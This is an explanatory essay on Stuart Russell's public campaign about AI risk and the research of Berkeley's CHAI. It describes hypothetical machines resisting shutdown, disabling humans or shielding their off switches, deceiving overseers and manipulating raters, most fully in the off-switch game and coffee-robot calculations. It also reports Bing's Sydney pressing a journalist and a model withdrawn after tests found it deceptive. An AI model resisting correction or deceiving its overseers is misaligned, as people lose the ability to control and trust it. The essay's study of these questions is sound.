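# Stuart Russell's Public Advocacy on AI Risk from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

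## Stuart Russell, his Berkeley center and the start of the campaign

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2014 he has argued publicly that AI, as engineers now build it, could escape human control, and that the field should change its methods before that happens. He has made this case in newspaper articles, lectures, a book, open letters and testimony to the US Senate. He also directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that works on the technical side of the problem.

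### Russell and his textbook

Russell earned a degree in physics at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he has stayed. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) credits him with pioneering work in the 1980s and 1990s on rationality, decision-making and machine learning. He also helped the United Nations design a seismic monitoring system for the treaty that bans nuclear tests. He has continued to receive honours since he turned to advocacy. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2025 (University of Oxford, 2025). The same year the AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, gave him a $25,000 prize, in part for "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety", according to Robohub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

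Most people in the field know Russell for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, later a director of research at Google. The first edition came out in 1995 (Carnegie Council, 2020), and new ones followed in 2003, 2009 and 2020. The book has been translated into 14 languages and is used to teach at 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Stuart Russell* (2025). Russell's worry about control predates 2014. The 2009 edition already explained the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, and cited earlier writers on its dangers. The fourth edition has new sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI (Pearson, *Artificial Intelligence*).

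This is why his warning carried weight. Until then the best-known warnings had come from people outside mainstream AI research, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and an AI researcher could dismiss them as the fears of people who had never built anything. That reply did not work against Russell, whose textbook the researcher had probably studied. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), a blog review of Russell's *Human Compatible*, valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought the subject worth a book. The foundation Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote that it knew of no comparably senior, mainstream academic more focused on the risks of advanced AI, though it was explaining its decision to fund him and so was hardly a neutral judge. The textbook's success is a reason to hear Russell out, but it is not evidence that he is right, and researchers of equal standing, including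 Yann LeCun, have considered his argument and disagreed.

### What CHAI is, and what it is not

CHAI opened in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell led it, with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan as co-investigators and collaborators. The group's aim, according to its website, is to turn AI research away from the ability to achieve arbitrary objectives and towards "provably beneficial" systems, which designers can show by argument or proof will serve people's interests. Much of the early programme concerned how a machine could learn what people value by observing them, for example through text and video, instead of receiving a finished list of goals. It also covered harder questions, such as how a machine should treat people whose choices are inconsistent, or trade one person's interests against another's. In 2021,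 Open Philanthropy recommended a larger grant of $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

The advocacy is mostly Russell's own, though reporters often conflate him with the center. He signed letters and gave evidence as an individual expert, and his first public warnings came two years before CHAI existed. His 2023 Senate testimony is in the first person throughout, even on CHAI's website. CHAI itself has mainly done and published research. It did join the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, which lists it as a member in *Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI)*. Russell and CHAI also share backers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, has sponsored CHAI and organised several of the open letters that Russell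 signed.

### Six terms

Russell's arguments use a few technical terms, most of which he explains for non-specialists in his written evidence to the Senate (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*).

An *objective* is the goal that people give a machine, such as checkmate for a chess program or the destination a driver types into a navigation app. Under the definition Russell gave the senators, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, whether or not those objectives are good.

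A *reward* is a number that scores a machine's behaviour. A program that plays draughts might receive plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* uses rewards to train a program. The program tries different actions, and the training procedure adjusts it to repeat more often those that led to higher rewards. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel used this method to train a draughts program that learned to beat him and appeared on television in 1956. The rewards define such a system's objective, although the finished program often contains no explicit statement of it.

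A *large language model* (LLM) is a system trained to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. After "Happy", it gives "birthday" a far higher probability than "under". The version of ChatGPT that Russell described in 2023 based each prediction on about the previous 3,000 words and had 175 billion adjustable numbers. Its developers then trained it further, first on sample conversations and later by reinforcement learning, with rewards derived from people's rankings of its answers.

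Russell uses *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) to mean AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every relevant respect. AlphaGo, a program built by the company DeepMind, beat the world's best Go player in 2017 but does not qualify, because it can only play Go. A single system that could do the work of a surgeon, a barrister or anybody else would qualify.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. A war that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Permanently losing control of every important decision to machines would count, even if nobody died. Russell has this loss of control in mind as much as extinction. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell*, he described the problem as keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than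 ourselves.

### The newspaper article of May 2014

The campaign more or less began with a British newspaper article published on 1 May 2014, just after the release of *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp about a scientist's mind inside a computer. In the article, *Stephen Hawking*, whose headline opened with the physicist's name, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) warned that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. The other two authors, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, were also physicists, so Russell was the only AI researcher of the four.

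In The Independent, they argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged so that it computes better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965, so the change might come explosively. They separated near-term worries about weapons that choose their own targets, and medium-term ones about economic dislocation, from the long-term question of whether people could control such machines at all. In the comparison that readers remembered, they imagined a superior alien civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply reply that the lights would be on, yet they thought the world was treating AI in roughly that way.

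Despite the article's dramatic tone, they asked for little. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four small non-profit institutes, and they closed by urging everyone to ask what could be done now to improve the odds. The University of Cambridge (2014) summed up the article as a call for more research and noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That centre was the first of the four institutes on their list, so the appeal was partly on behalf of colleagues.

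The argument also did not explain why a superhuman machine would do anything harmful. It only gave grounds for thinking that such machines are possible and might arrive quickly.

### "Of Myths and Moonshine"

Russell filled this gap six months later, after Edge, a website where scientists and writers answer one another's essays, published a long attack on the whole discussion by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over was a kind of religion. He said it hid the millions of people whose unpaid work, such as translations, made the software run, and drew attention away from real dangers. He asked readers to imagine cheap drones that fly about and kill people. He argued that it would make no difference whether teenagers or a computer program directed them, because the harm comes from the "actuator", the part of a system that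 acts on the physical world. In his view, society should therefore worry about the actuator.

Russell's reply, "Of Myths and Moonshine", began with Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, according to the account Russell cites, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that makes it possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in the same exchange that human-level AI might be centuries off. Russell answered that a breakthrough can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible.

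It is a good story but a limited argument. One famous denial that proved wrong overnight shows that denials by experts are a poor guarantee, but not how often they fail. Experts have also promised technologies, such as fusion power, that came decades late or have yet to arrive. Russell did not claim more than the story supports. He granted that many arguments for AI risk were unconvincing, especially the ones about machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil, and wrote that no proof of disaster was necessary, only a convincing argument for a possibility that is more than infinitesimal. He did not say how much more, which matters a good deal in deciding how much money or delay the possibility is worth.

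The argument Russell found convincing concerned competence. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, records its core. The goal that people give a machine may not match humanity's values, which are very hard to pin down. And any sufficiently capable machine will tend to protect its own existence and gather resources, since both help with almost any task. Russell put the first point mathematically. If a system chooses values for *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extremes for a small gain in the objective. For example, a program that plans a factory's production for output alone would accept any amount of poison in the river to produce one more unit. The effect appears only where the neglected quantities trade off against the objective, as a great many do in the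 real world.

This also at least partly answers Lanier's point about actuators. Russell noted that a capable system with an internet connection can already reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it doesn't need a drone to act on the world. He did not address Lanier's economic complaint that people whose work trains the software see none of the money.

Russell wanted the field to change its goals. He wrote that researchers should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values" rather than pure intelligence, and should treat this work as an ordinary part of AI, as fusion researchers treat containment. He thought regulating basic research would be infeasible and misdirected.

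His views on regulation and on the term "alignment" both changed. By 2023 he was telling senators that regulation had a huge role to play. In October 2026 he told The Information, for *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, that governments should require AI models to be certified before they reach the market, as airliners are. He also said that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). People had taken the word to mean machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he considers unattainable. The shift on regulation is smaller than it looks, because certifying products is different from policing basic research. His regret about "alignment" seems more interesting, because he did so much to spread the idea.

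### The open letter of January 2015

From 2 to 4 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The Cambridge centre (CSER) helped to organise it and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*. The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). More than 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, when CSER announced the letter in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the count later passed 11,000. Russell is listed first among the signatories. He also wrote the longer accompanying paper of examples, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey. But the institute organised the letter, and Tegmark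 was its contact.

The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", in fields from law and economics to computer security. They summed up the purpose as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They proposed no limits. The text refers to "potential pitfalls" but does not mention extinction or machines out of control.

The letter's mildness explains who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia all did. LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though both later disputed Russell's claims about the danger. The letter is good evidence that by 2015 leading researchers considered safety a respectable subject, but people who cite it as evidence that those researchers shared Russell's view of the stakes are overreading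 it.

The letter did bring money, including a $10 million gift for research grants along its lines, which Musk announced on 15 January and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. When Open Philanthropy reviewed Russell's finances the following year, it found that his existing funds included about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, and it then added the far larger grant that set up CHAI. Russell meanwhile took the argument to general audiences. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarises a public lecture he gave at Cambridge in 2015, which covered containing AI systems, giving them the right values, and common misconceptions of the risk.

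Since then, Russell has argued that giving a capable machine a fixed objective, an approach to AI he calls the standard model, makes it dangerous. Even a robot sent to fetch coffee, he argues, would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. He cites social media recommender systems, which pick what each user sees, as an existing example of the problem. He presented these arguments to the public in *Human Compatible* (2019) and the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. He has also warned of a more immediate danger, that small autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction, and has long campaigned for a treaty against them, including through another open letter in 2015. His later advocacy included the two public statements of 2023 on advanced AI, testimony to the Senate and in court, and helping to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

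## The argument that fixed objectives make capable machines dangerous

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) gives the fullest version of the argument. Russell wrote the book for general readers but hoped it would also push specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. The argument begins with how engineers build AI, predicts what will happen when machines built that way become very capable, and ends with a proposal for building them differently. It does not depend on machines being conscious. Russell points out that if a program will carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that it is conscious does not change the prediction.

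### The standard model

The standard model, Russell's name for building machines around a fixed objective, extends well beyond AI. Control engineers minimise a cost function, statisticians minimise a loss function, and economists design policies to maximise welfare. In all these fields, people choose the objective beforehand, and nothing in the calculation tests whether it was the right one.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the danger in 1960, after Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to outplay its author. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, Wiener wrote, they "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. Russell objects to how the field defines success. Machines are usually considered better the more effectively they achieve whatever objective people gave them, so if the objective is wrong, progress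 makes things worse.

### What objectives leave out

Russell calls a badly specified objective the King Midas problem. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The wish was clear and he got exactly what he asked for, so his food, drink and family also turned to gold.

The book has a domestic version in which a robot must feed hungry children while their parents work late. The fridge is empty, so the robot cooks the cat, because it has information about the cat's nutritional value but none about its sentimental value. No parent would think to write a rule against this, because people don't need to be told. An objective for a machine that acts in the whole world would have to include everything else that people don't need to be told.

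Designers could add prohibitions as they think of them. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested requiring Russell's imaginary coffee-fetching robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell answered that such a robot might leave the switch alone and surround it with a moat full of piranhas. He compares writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which governments have failed to do for thousands of years. The comparison is good, but tax law still raises a great deal of revenue despite its loopholes. Imperfect rules can work well enough when the people they bind are not much cleverer than the people who enforce them, so Russell's case depends on machines becoming much cleverer than their supervisors.

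### Why greater ability makes the omission worse

A weak machine with a bad objective is a nuisance, but its owner can switch it off, correct the objective and try again. According to InternetUA, in October 2026 Russell gave the example of a laboratory robot that can only drive around the building and obey commands such as going to the lift. Its designers can foresee most of what might go wrong.

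A more capable machine can affect more of the world, so an omission from its objective can matter in more ways. It can also find plans in which people's attempts to correct it are just another obstacle to overcome. Besides protecting itself and gathering resources, as Russell warned in 2014, such a machine might gain time by deceiving people into thinking its objective is reasonable. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) expected the standard model to become "progressively untenable" as AI moved into real-world use.

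The argument depends mostly on this premise, which requires more than skill. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but Russell explains that its whole world consists of the 361 points on a board. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the people who could unplug it, so it can't plan around them. A machine becomes dangerous in Russell's sense only if it has information about people and off switches and plans far enough ahead to use it. He wrote in 2019 that several breakthroughs were still missing.

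### Three principles

Russell does not conclude that people should write better objectives. He thinks they cannot write a complete one, and that machines should therefore not treat any written objective as final. He proposes three principles, as guidance for researchers and not as laws for machines to obey:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
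3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole future life in full detail, and choosing between them. The machine gives no weight to its own survival, except where people would mind losing it. It also does not adopt anyone's preferences as its own. A robot that watches Russell's morning routine should learn that he wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. It should also keep a separate model of each person, since Russell is not proposing to install one approved set of values. Weighing one person's preferences against another's is much harder, and his provisional answer is to treat everyone equally.

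Learning from behaviour is different from copying it. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, Russell writes, the machine should learn how much he wants them educated rather than learn to take bribes.

Russell calls this kind of situation an assistance game, and a small example shows how a person can teach a machine in one. Harriet, the human, values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Robbie, her robot, has only the information that the two values add up to a dollar. Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Without Robbie, Harriet would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would respond with 90 more staples, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each and the total is $51. So Harriet does best to give up ten cents at the start, which signals to Robbie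 that she has no strong preference. This code follows from both players pursuing Harriet's interests, without anyone programming it into them.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can also give a machine a reason to let people switch it off. Russell worked this out with three colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), before he wrote the book. The paper describes a machine that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to stop it.

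In the book's version, Robbie is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking's value to her, minus the price, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

- Booking at once is worth 10, the average of that range.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 18. There is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the plan and lets it go ahead, and the average value is then 30. There is a 40% chance that she stops it, for a value of 0. So the total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

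Waiting is worth 8 more than booking because Harriet's veto prevents an expected loss of 8 (a 40% chance of a bad booking times an average loss of 20).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. Let U be the plan's value to the person, P a probability and E an average. If the person stops every bad plan and no good one, the gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

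Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] ).

This is the smaller of the plan's expected good and its expected harm. For the hotel, those are 18 and 8, so the result is 8. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad.

The gain from asking disappears when the machine is certain. If Robbie is certain that booking is worth 10, asking is also worth 10, so Robbie has no reason to ask. If Harriet might veto the booking by mistake, Robbie has a reason not to ask. A machine built on the standard model is always in this position because it treats its objective as known.

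AI researchers had a respectable reason for ignoring uncertainty about the objective. They usually model an agent mathematically as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which it chooses actions step by step, with chance outcomes and numerical rewards. An agent that is unsure of the rewards loses nothing by acting on their average, but only if it can't learn more about them. A person who reaches for the off switch gives the agent information about the rewards.

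People also make mistakes. Suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever her true preference. Waiting is then worth 18 − 26ε, because her errors block some good bookings and let some bad ones through. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 15.4, still well above the 10 for booking without asking. A more confident machine has much less reason to wait. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, a critique in a philosophy journal, moved the range to between −10 and +90, so that Robbie is 90% sure Harriet will like the hotel. Asking then gains only half a point, and an error rate of little more than 1% eliminates that gain.

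| Possible value of the hotel to Harriet | Book at once | Ask first, if she never errs | Error rate above which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | about 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2% |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Machines should sometimes overrule people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation that justifies this also lets an overconfident machine overrule an adult.

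They calculated what the machine gains by waiting when the person errs mostly at low stakes and the machine's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain is σ² times the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the plan gets better, minus |μ| times the probability that the person overrules the machine. Waiting is therefore worth more when the machine is uncertain and less when it has a strong prior opinion. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic, solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

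Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also noted that the off switch is the machine's only source of information in their game. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

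### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The theorem assumes that the machine's uncertainty is of the right kind. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it isn't (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the technical name for the Berkeley approach). In Carey's example, programmers have a one in ten chance of getting a sign wrong in the machine's formula for human reward. A risky action is equally likely to gain the person 2 or lose them 50, while a safe one gains 1. The faulty machine calculates that the risky action gains either 2 or 54. It is uncertain which, but it chooses the risky action in both cases, so no instruction changes what it does, including an instruction to shut down. The loss of 50 happens 5% of the time, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, more than the maximum possible gain of 2.

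In Carey's example, hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown command solved the problem until Carey gave the machine a way to avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey concluded that a switch of last resort should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the machine's entire model being right.

The Berkeley group had identified part of this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues, which considers robots with wrong models of people. A robot obeys too little if its model omits something the person cares about, and obeys more if its model includes things the person doesn't care about. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, since a robot with a perfect model can do better than a blindly obedient one, but that designs should err towards obedience until then.

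Russell returned to the problem in the book. Suppose Robbie rules out any value for a paperclip below 25 cents, but Harriet's true value is 12 cents. More evidence will then make Robbie increasingly certain that the value is 25 cents, until it behaves like an old-fashioned machine with a fixed and wrong objective. Russell's answer is that designers should give some probability to every preference a person could logically have, and leave room for ones nobody has listed. A machine that manages the climate might turn the sky orange for a small gain elsewhere if its list of human preferences omits the colour of the sky. A better machine would infer from Harriet's otherwise inexplicable choices that its list was missing something.

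Russell admitted that he knew of no working machine of this kind, so the answer is more a research programme than a rebuttal. It also fits his own example better than Carey's, because leaving room for unknown preferences does not help much if the bug is in the code that does the learning.

Neth's objection is more fundamental because it doesn't depend on a bug. People mishear, lie, and deceive themselves about what they want, so a well-informed machine will give some probability to misleading answers. Such a machine always has reason to listen, provided that it can still decide for itself afterwards, but it won't necessarily defer. In the confident version of the hotel example, with an error rate of 2%, Robbie does best to book the hotel no matter what Harriet says. Whether a machine defers therefore depends on the probabilities it started with, which are presumably as hard to get right as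 the objective was. This seems to me the most damaging criticism of the off-switch result, since the approach was meant to avoid the need to specify human preferences correctly in advance.

Neth argues that this creates a dilemma for Russell's goal of provably beneficial AI. Proofs of deference need strong assumptions that real machines may not meet, and weaker assumptions prove very little. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how rationally they pursue it. Someone who keeps missing the train may dislike travelling or be bad with timetables. Designers therefore have to build in some assumption about human rationality, and how well the machine defers depends on how accurate that assumption is.

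None of these critics defends fixed objectives. Neth, who presented the paper at a CHAI workshop, accepts the broad idea of teaching machines as they go along and grants that an uncertain machine might defer most of the time. The off-switch game shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction without being programmed to obey, but it does not guarantee that a real machine will have one.

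### Language models and goals that nobody wrote

Large language models fit the standard model awkwardly. Their developers choose an objective, predicting the next word, but Russell told the US Senate in 2023 that the models may be forming objectives of their own, and that nobody has a way to find out what those are.

Russell reasoned that a language model learns by imitating human writing. People often choose their words to serve a larger goal, such as winning an election, selling a product or persuading somebody to marry them. A system that learns to imitate those choices may also learn the goals, as modes of writing that a conversation can trigger. Russell's example was "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It continued even when Roose tried to change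 the subject to garden rakes. The goals may also conflict, since the same model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

Sydney's behaviour suggests that the model had a goal but doesn't establish it. Love letters and obsessive characters are common in human writing, so a system that merely continued the pattern of the conversation would produce much the same text. Russell himself said that nobody understood how such models work internally.

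If he is right, the argument applies more widely, but the explanation for the danger changes. A capable machine pursuing the wrong goal is still dangerous wherever the goal came from. But Midas could have reread his wish before making it, whereas a developer cannot inspect a goal that a model has absorbed from millions of writers. A household robot would probably be less likely to harm the cat, because a model trained on so much human writing has plenty of information about how people feel about their pets. The book itself listed books, films and television among the reasons for optimism, because machines could learn human preferences from them.

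Training machines by imitation poses a bigger problem for Russell's remedy than for his diagnosis. His principles require a machine to learn that a person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself, and imitation blurs this distinction. They also assume that designers can give the machine the objective of satisfying human preferences and make it uncertain about what those preferences are, but training a network to predict text offers no obvious way to build in either.

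Reinforcement learning from human ratings, the last stage of ChatGPT's training, again gives the system an objective that people chose. Russell had objected to this method in the book, writing that if people's feedback is the reward, a system will inevitably work out how to control the people and force them to give high scores. He would have the machine treat a score as evidence about what people want, so that faking the score would only destroy information. "Inevitably" is too strong for the chatbots trained this way, which have not taken control of their raters. Whether the warning holds for far more capable systems depends on the rest of his argument about ability.

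### The interview of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that the model was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information.

In this interview, Russell regretted introducing the term "alignment" and called perfect alignment unattainable. According to InternetUA, he also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to work on its own. His 2019 book made a similar point. A machine that had finished learning what people want would have no reason left to ask them, which is harmless only if what it learned is correct. The book allowed for a good outcome, in which the robot Robbie's beliefs about Harriet converge on the truth and she never wants to switch it off, but by 2026 Russell was telling people not to count on that.

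Russell also criticised a proposal by the leaders of the AI company Anthropic to slow AI development, and called for compulsory certification instead. This moves much of the burden from the machine's design to outside inspection. That makes sense if no one can yet build the machines he proposed, which would be uncertain about their objectives, but inspectors would have as much difficulty as developers in finding out a language model's goals.

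The scrapped model only partly supports Russell's argument. He had predicted that a capable machine with a bad objective might deceive people, but a model could also learn deceit from human writing, and the two problems would need different fixes. The tests also exposed the problem and OpenAI was still able to withdraw the model, whereas Russell fears a machine that could pass the tests or prevent its withdrawal.

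## The coffee-robot argument and the exchange with Yann LeCun

Russell's warning depends on machines resisting correction, and he argues that they will do so even if nobody gives them a survival instinct. His argument is a case of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals lead a capable agent to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. Nick Bostrom published the standard statement in 2012. Russell's shorter version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In September 2019 he defended it against Yann LeCun in a long Facebook thread. LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on neural networks.

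### "Don't Fear the Terminator"

The thread began when LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article he had written with Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, for the 26 September 2019 
Scientific American. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own ancestors. As counterexamples, they cited orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants, which live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They believed that AI systems, which never went through natural selection, lack the survival instinct it gave animals and will serve whatever goals people set. They thought that weapons, lost jobs and failures in life-critical software deserved more worry than an accidental takeover.

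The article's point about evolution is a fair reply to the films but doesn't answer Russell's argument. Evolution is one way to produce a creature that protects itself, but there may be others. Russell's argument begins with a machine that serves the goal people set, which is where the article stops. A commenter, Elliot Olds, pointed this out at once. He wrote that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because shutdown would interfere with making money. He added that he had never seen LeCun address the point.

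LeCun and Russell had already clashed over the argument in the press. Vanity Fair had quoted Russell calling LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and saying that people had explained the matter to LeCun in very simple terms. LeCun took this as being called stupid. He pasted the passage into the thread and replied that he understood the argument perfectly, but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people could build superintelligent machines yet were foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Ben Pace transcribed the whole exchange in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

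### The coffee robot as a calculation

Russell answered Olds's challenge with a toy Markov decision process. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell wrote that the robot will necessarily press the button as part of the optimal solution, without any hatred, desire for power or built-in emotion. He called this a simple mathematical observation.

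He gave no numbers. The ones that follow are an added illustration and not his, but they show that "however small" needs a condition. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off on the way with probability *p*. Going straight for the coffee is then worth 1 − *p*. Pressing the button first removes the risk but takes one extra step, and the robot values a reward that comes one step later at a fraction *g* of its full worth. Pressing is therefore worth *g*, and the robot presses when

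*g* > 1 − *p*.

If *g* is 0.99 and *p* is 5%, pressing is worth 0.99 and going straight is worth 0.95, so the robot disables the human. If *p* is 0.5%, going straight is worth 0.995 and the robot leaves the human alone, because the delay lowers the expected value more than the risk does. Russell's "however small" holds only if disabling the human loses no value.

This correction doesn't help LeCun much, because small risks add up over a longer job. If the human has a 0.5% chance of switching the robot off at each step, the total risk over a three-step trip is about 1.5%, and the robot presses the button again.

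A safeguard helps far more. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *h* whenever the robot disables the human. Pressing is now worth *g* − *h*, and the robot presses only if

*h* < *g* − (1 − *p*).

In the 5% case, the right-hand side is 0.04, so any penalty above 4% of the coffee's value protects the human. A penalty greater than the coffee's value protects the human at every *p*. LeCun was right on this point, and the safeguard can be written in one line.

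But Zador mentioned that a robot could also stay on by putting an impenetrable force field around the off switch. That harms nobody, so the penalty does not apply. Suppose putting up the field takes two steps.

| What the robot does first | Value if *p* = 5% | Value if *p* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (goes straight for the coffee) | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Disables the human | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disables the human, with a penalty of 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
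| Puts a force field around the switch | 0.98 | 0.98 |

With the penalty in place and *p* at 5%, the robot builds the force field, and it would do so even if the work took five steps. The designers could penalise force fields as well, and then whatever the robot found next. So LeCun and Russell essentially agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether people can write penalties completely enough for a machine that is better than they are at finding gaps. No toy model can settle that, because whoever builds the model has to list every available action in advance.

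### LeCun's five replies

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked him to respond to Russell's point. LeCun gave five replies, some much stronger than others.

LeCun began by noting that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. This is true of the toy model and is a reasonable argument for giving machines short, limited jobs. But the robot disables the human before it delivers the coffee, and some of the jobs people most want machines to do, such as stock trading, are never finished.

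LeCun's second reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms. The penalty *h* is such a term, and it protects only against the dangers its author anticipated. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, made the point more gently, asking why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values, though she accepted that alignment was still a research challenge. Richard Mallah answered that there were too many caveats to add one by one, and that people had strong financial reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell pointed to the textbook he had co-written ("Check the textbook!") and answered that engineers build such machines all the time, because the standard model assumes a fixed, known objective.

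LeCun's third reply is the best. He said that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to a machine's objective when it behaved badly in a way nobody had foreseen, much as societies use education and law to correct people. He added later that machines should be easier to correct than people, since engineers can change their objectives directly. Designers would not have to foresee everything, but the machine would have to accept the change, and whether it would is the point in dispute. If the human in the toy model might rewrite the robot's objective instead of switching it off, the robot has the same incentive to resist, because it will not fetch coffee once it stops pursuing it. LeCun's mechanism would therefore have to work on a machine that gains by blocking it, and Russell's off-switch game was an attempt to remove that gain.

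LeCun also argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs leave it open to physical attack. He wrote that a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This is a useful correction to stories about all-powerful machines, but an attack only helps if people realise in time that it is needed and can reach every computer the machine runs on. The virus example also counts against his argument, because it shows how vulnerable people are.

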